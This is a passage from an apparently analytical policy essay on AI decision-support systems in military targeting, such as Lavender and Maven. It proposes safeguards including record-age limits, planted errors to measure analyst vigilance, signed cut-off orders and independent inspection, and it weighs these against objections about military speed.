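Here r is the share of such records that become wrong in each period, and t is the number of periods since someone last checked. If 1 per cent of listed buildings change use every year, about 7 per cent of seven-year-old records are wrong, and using only records checked within the past year keeps that share at or below 1 per cent. In a city under bombardment, where perhaps a tenth of households move every day, 1 per cent of the records of who lives in each house are wrong after a little over two hours. An army could estimate r by rechecking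 a random sample of its old records.

Commanders must be able to waive the block in an emergency, but if they waive it for most targets, it becomes just another alert, so the army should count the waivers. Staff might also attach a recent photograph without studying it. To prevent this, the form could include a question that staff can answer only from the new image, such as how many entrances the building has.

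A doubt or dissenting note should stay attached to the place or person in every database, and the target should not move forward until a named officer answers the note in writing. This would address the 2019 failure, in which an analyst noticed the school but the note never reached the target database. Only one case supports this measure, though it is well documented. Busy officers may start closing notes with a stock phrase. Sending the answer back to the analyst who raised the doubt would make that harder, and an auditor could read a sample of closed notes.

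Target verification involves several decisions that software can blur together. The legal scholar Renato Wolf separates them in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* (Israel Law Review, 2025). Soldiers who meet someone on the battlefield usually have to decide only whether he belongs to the enemy force, or only whether he is the individual they want. An army using a system like Lavender has to decide both, because it classifies a man from data and then has to find him. Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions applies at every stage. Carefully establishing that a factory is military would be pointless if pilots then attacked from too high to tell it from civilian factories nearby.

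Wolf also distinguishes the facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany them, such as changing phones often. A uniform is also a proxy, though usually a very reliable one. The distinction matters for tracking because a man may stop fighting but keep his old habits, and software that relies on those habits will continue to list him. A pipeline could require at least one piece of recent evidence about what the person does. The Israeli army's earlier rule, which reportedly required two human sources, may have partly served this purpose.

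The proportionality judgement should be a separate decision from identification. Analysts would first record who or what the target is and how sure they are. The commander would then write down what the strike should achieve and what would be lost by waiting, before seeing any civilian-casualty limit. This is meant to keep a high score or a low casualty estimate from replacing the judgement. The support for this measure comes from officers' accounts of Gaza and general research on anchoring, not from trials with commanders. The measure would become less effective if commanders pasted "degrades enemy capability" into every file. An inspector can check for this by asking whether the same sentence would fit any other target on the list.

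### Measures for tracing

A cap on how many targets an analyst can approve per hour would address the shortage of time. A cap of three would allow an average of 20 minutes for each approved target. The advantage of capping approvals instead of reviews is that refusals don't count toward the limit. The reports from Gaza show why a cap might be needed, but the experiments on deference did not vary how long people had, so nobody knows what number would be right. Analysts could also come to treat the cap as a quota, or approve three targets in a minute and wait out the rest of the hour, so the software should also record how long each file was open and which documents the analyst read.

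Analysts should record their own view before they see the software's rating. They would read the evidence, write "fighter", "not a fighter" or "cannot tell", and give a reason. This is meant to stop the rating from shaping their later thinking. It may not prevent deference, because the volunteers in the drone experiments also gave their own answer first, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. But the record would let an army count the reversals and ask for a reason for each.

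The practice has a further weakness if analysts see only people whom the software rated high, because seeing a name then amounts to a recommendation. To correct this, the army could mix in some people whom the software rated low. Analysts under pressure might also write "cannot tell" every time, but supervisors would notice this if they checked the totals.

Inserting known errors into the queue measures whether the analysts catch mistakes. Wolf argues that an army needs to establish how often its software wrongly lists civilians and how often the human operators detect this, because the two rates together determine how many mistakes survive. Planted errors give a way of estimating both:

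real errors per 100 names = real names rightly rejected per 100 ÷ share of planted errors caught

The figures for these two units are invented:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Real names rightly rejected, per 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated real errors, per 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Real errors that get through, per 100 | 1 | 16 |

Both units reject the same number of names, so anyone who looked only at rejections would think them equally careful. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange and gets harder as analysts learn what the fakes look like. It also requires a fair number of fakes, since with 50 planted names, a measured catch rate of 80 per cent is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The software must remove each fake before it leaves the analyst's desk, because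 the address listed for it may be a real family's home.

How many errors analysts catch depends on the information they have. Wolf distinguishes a plausibility check, in which the operator uses the software's own data to judge whether the result seems right, from a check that uses information the software did not have. Confirming that a target is male is a check of the second kind, but it catches few errors. A recent report from someone who knows the man would be far more useful.

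A log of reasons lets inspectors trace an outcome back to people's decisions. It should record what the analyst saw, when they saw it, and why they approved or refused the recommendation. This alone could make the analyst even easier to blame, so each entry should also include the cut-off and review rule in force at the time, and who set them. Logged reasons quickly become uninformative when a form offers a menu and everyone picks the top item. Inspectors would also still have to question the people involved, because a log shows what they did but not what they understood.

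The officer who sets a cut-off should sign the order for it by name. Wolf writes that a commander must quantify how many more fighters and how many more civilians a lower cut-off would add to the list, and weigh the two. The order could therefore state the measured error rate, the number of civilians the cut-off will probably put on the list, and an expiry date. A unit that wanted to lower the cut-off, as officers said happened in Gaza, would need a new sample and a new signature.

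This measure is probably the most valuable one for tracing, because it gives one person both the knowledge and the responsibility before any strike. It also requires few resources. It is weakest when command changes, because a successor may renew an inherited order without reading it. Requiring a new test at each renewal would at least show the successor a new number.

### What official and expert bodies ask for

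International bodies have so far made less specific recommendations. Writing for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether decision support needs its own multilateral process, build on what they have learned from governing autonomous weapons, and commission research on the gaps. These steps could lead to rules, but none would change targeting practice in the near term.

The International Committee of the Red Cross called its approach to military AI "human-centred" in the title of a 2020 paper. Wolf cites the committee's April 2025 submission to the United Nations among works that stress the duty to verify targets when using decision support. He also lists ways to reduce bias, citing a consultation that the Red Cross held with the Geneva Academy. These include selecting suitable operators, training them to notice biased recommendations, and giving them reasonable hours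 and enough time. Capping approvals and planting errors would make this advice measurable.

Wolf's own contribution is to examine the choice of method, features and cut-off as well as the operator. He sets no acceptable error rate, because he thinks it depends on how burdensome each precaution is and how many civilians it would spare. If software is wrong about two people in ten, halving its errors would remove 100 mistakes from a list of 1,000. If it is wrong about one in 100, halving them would remove five. An army could reasonably accept a long delay to remove 100 mistakes but not to remove five.

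### Changes at US Central Command

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Nobody has published figures on how well the changes work, and some defence officials still worry that old data could cause another such strike.

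A second machine check fits Calvert's principle of redundancy, which allows for AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Whether it improves tracking depends on the data it uses. At Minab, software that consulted only the official database would have confirmed the mistake, whereas public maps and business listings might have exposed it.

The number of flags also has to be manageable. Suppose a checker goes through 10,000 records, of which 100 are wrong. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. That produces 585 flags, with between five and six false alarms for every real error. At 20 minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 24 people a working day, which seems reasonable for finding 90 errors. But analysts who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss them, and a commander in a hurry can bypass a flag as easily as an alert about old data. The check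 would be more effective if an unanswered flag blocked the target.

Maven also cannot correct the official database by itself. That is sensible, because an automatic edit could introduce new errors. But if an analyst reads the flag and drops the target, and nobody updates the database, the next planner to use it will find the old label. The flag should therefore create a task for a named person at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database.

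The second check does little for tracing unless it brings in a person who understands the system and recognises their own moral responsibility, since no program can recognise its own. Like any extra reviewer, the checking software may also make the analysts less careful. An officer who knew what kinds of error the software misses, and had to answer every flag in writing, would be much better placed to satisfy the tracing condition.

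### The objection from military speed

Armies bought these systems for speed. Bloomberg Government describes a memo in which the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a "program of record", giving it stable funding, as part of a plan to accelerate decisions with AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Caps, blocks and written reasons would slow this down. A commander could fairly object that delay can also kill people, because a missile launcher that isn't destroyed promptly may fire on a city later that day.

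The usual reply is that the law requires only feasible precautions. States have generally taken "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, an army may weigh slower operations, extra staff, danger to its own troops and a greater chance of losing the target against the civilians a precaution would save. A launcher on live video therefore does not need the same checks as a building on a list that planners compiled years ago. The age limit would hardly affect the launcher anyway, since the evidence for it is minutes old.

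Reviewing fixed targets takes few people relative to the size of a campaign. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 333 hours, or one working day for 42 people, and planners can do most of it before the war. Reviewing 13,000 over a month takes about 18 people a day. Finding trained staff may be difficult, and a second reviewer for each target would double these numbers. If software cuts planning from hours to minutes, an army could also spend part of the time it saves on checking.

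Commanders could abuse the word "feasible" by treating every delay as impractical. Wolf notes that military disadvantage never excuses a deliberate attack on civilians, and that a strike without the precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. If an army plans 1,000 strikes for the first day and then has no time to check them, it created the shortage itself, and it should have to show what it would have lost by striking 600.

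More strikes may not bring victory. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This weakens the assumption that every hour spent checking seriously harms a military campaign, though one war is not enough to show that a slower campaign would have gone better.

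An army that relies on the legal reply could not also claim meaningful human control. In a desperate battle, spending 20 minutes on each target may be impossible, and a hurried strike may then be lawful. But that would not show that the pipeline tracked the facts or that anyone understood what the software was doing.

### Who could inspect a secret system

Calvert reviews "contestable AI", a school of design that builds in ways for affected people to challenge a decision. The people in a targeted house cannot do this, so someone has to inspect on their behalf. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion article from July 2026, Brian Hudson objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

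Military inspectors have access but often lack independence. A general from outside Central Command investigated the Minab strike, and Central Command then kept the report for further review. Congress's auditors are more independent. They pointed out deficiencies in the target database in 2020 but could not make anyone fix them. An effective inspectorate would need security clearance, a place outside the chain of command, and the right to publish without the approval of the command it inspects.

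A military using such a pipeline could publish figures without naming any targets, including how often commanders waived the age limit, how many planted errors analysts caught, and how many dissenting notes went unanswered. An enemy might learn something from these figures, so they could be published after a delay of some months. Units would also try to improve their figures in ways that have little to do with accuracy, for example by making the planted errors easier to catch, so the inspectors should write those errors themselves.

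People without clearance can judge a system only by its results. The United Nations mission reached its finding on Minab without seeing the Pentagon's inquiry, but EconoTimes noted that AI's role remained unresolved while that inquiry was unpublished. Shabibi faced a similar problem in Somalia, with no record of which strikes involved AI. If every strike record listed the software that contributed to the strike, a cleared inspector could draw 50 strikes at random and look up the age of the evidence, the analyst's first view and the name of the officer who set the cut-off. The inspector could also run the change-one-fact test on a copy of the system. Such records would help settle the dispute in Israel over how analysts checked names.
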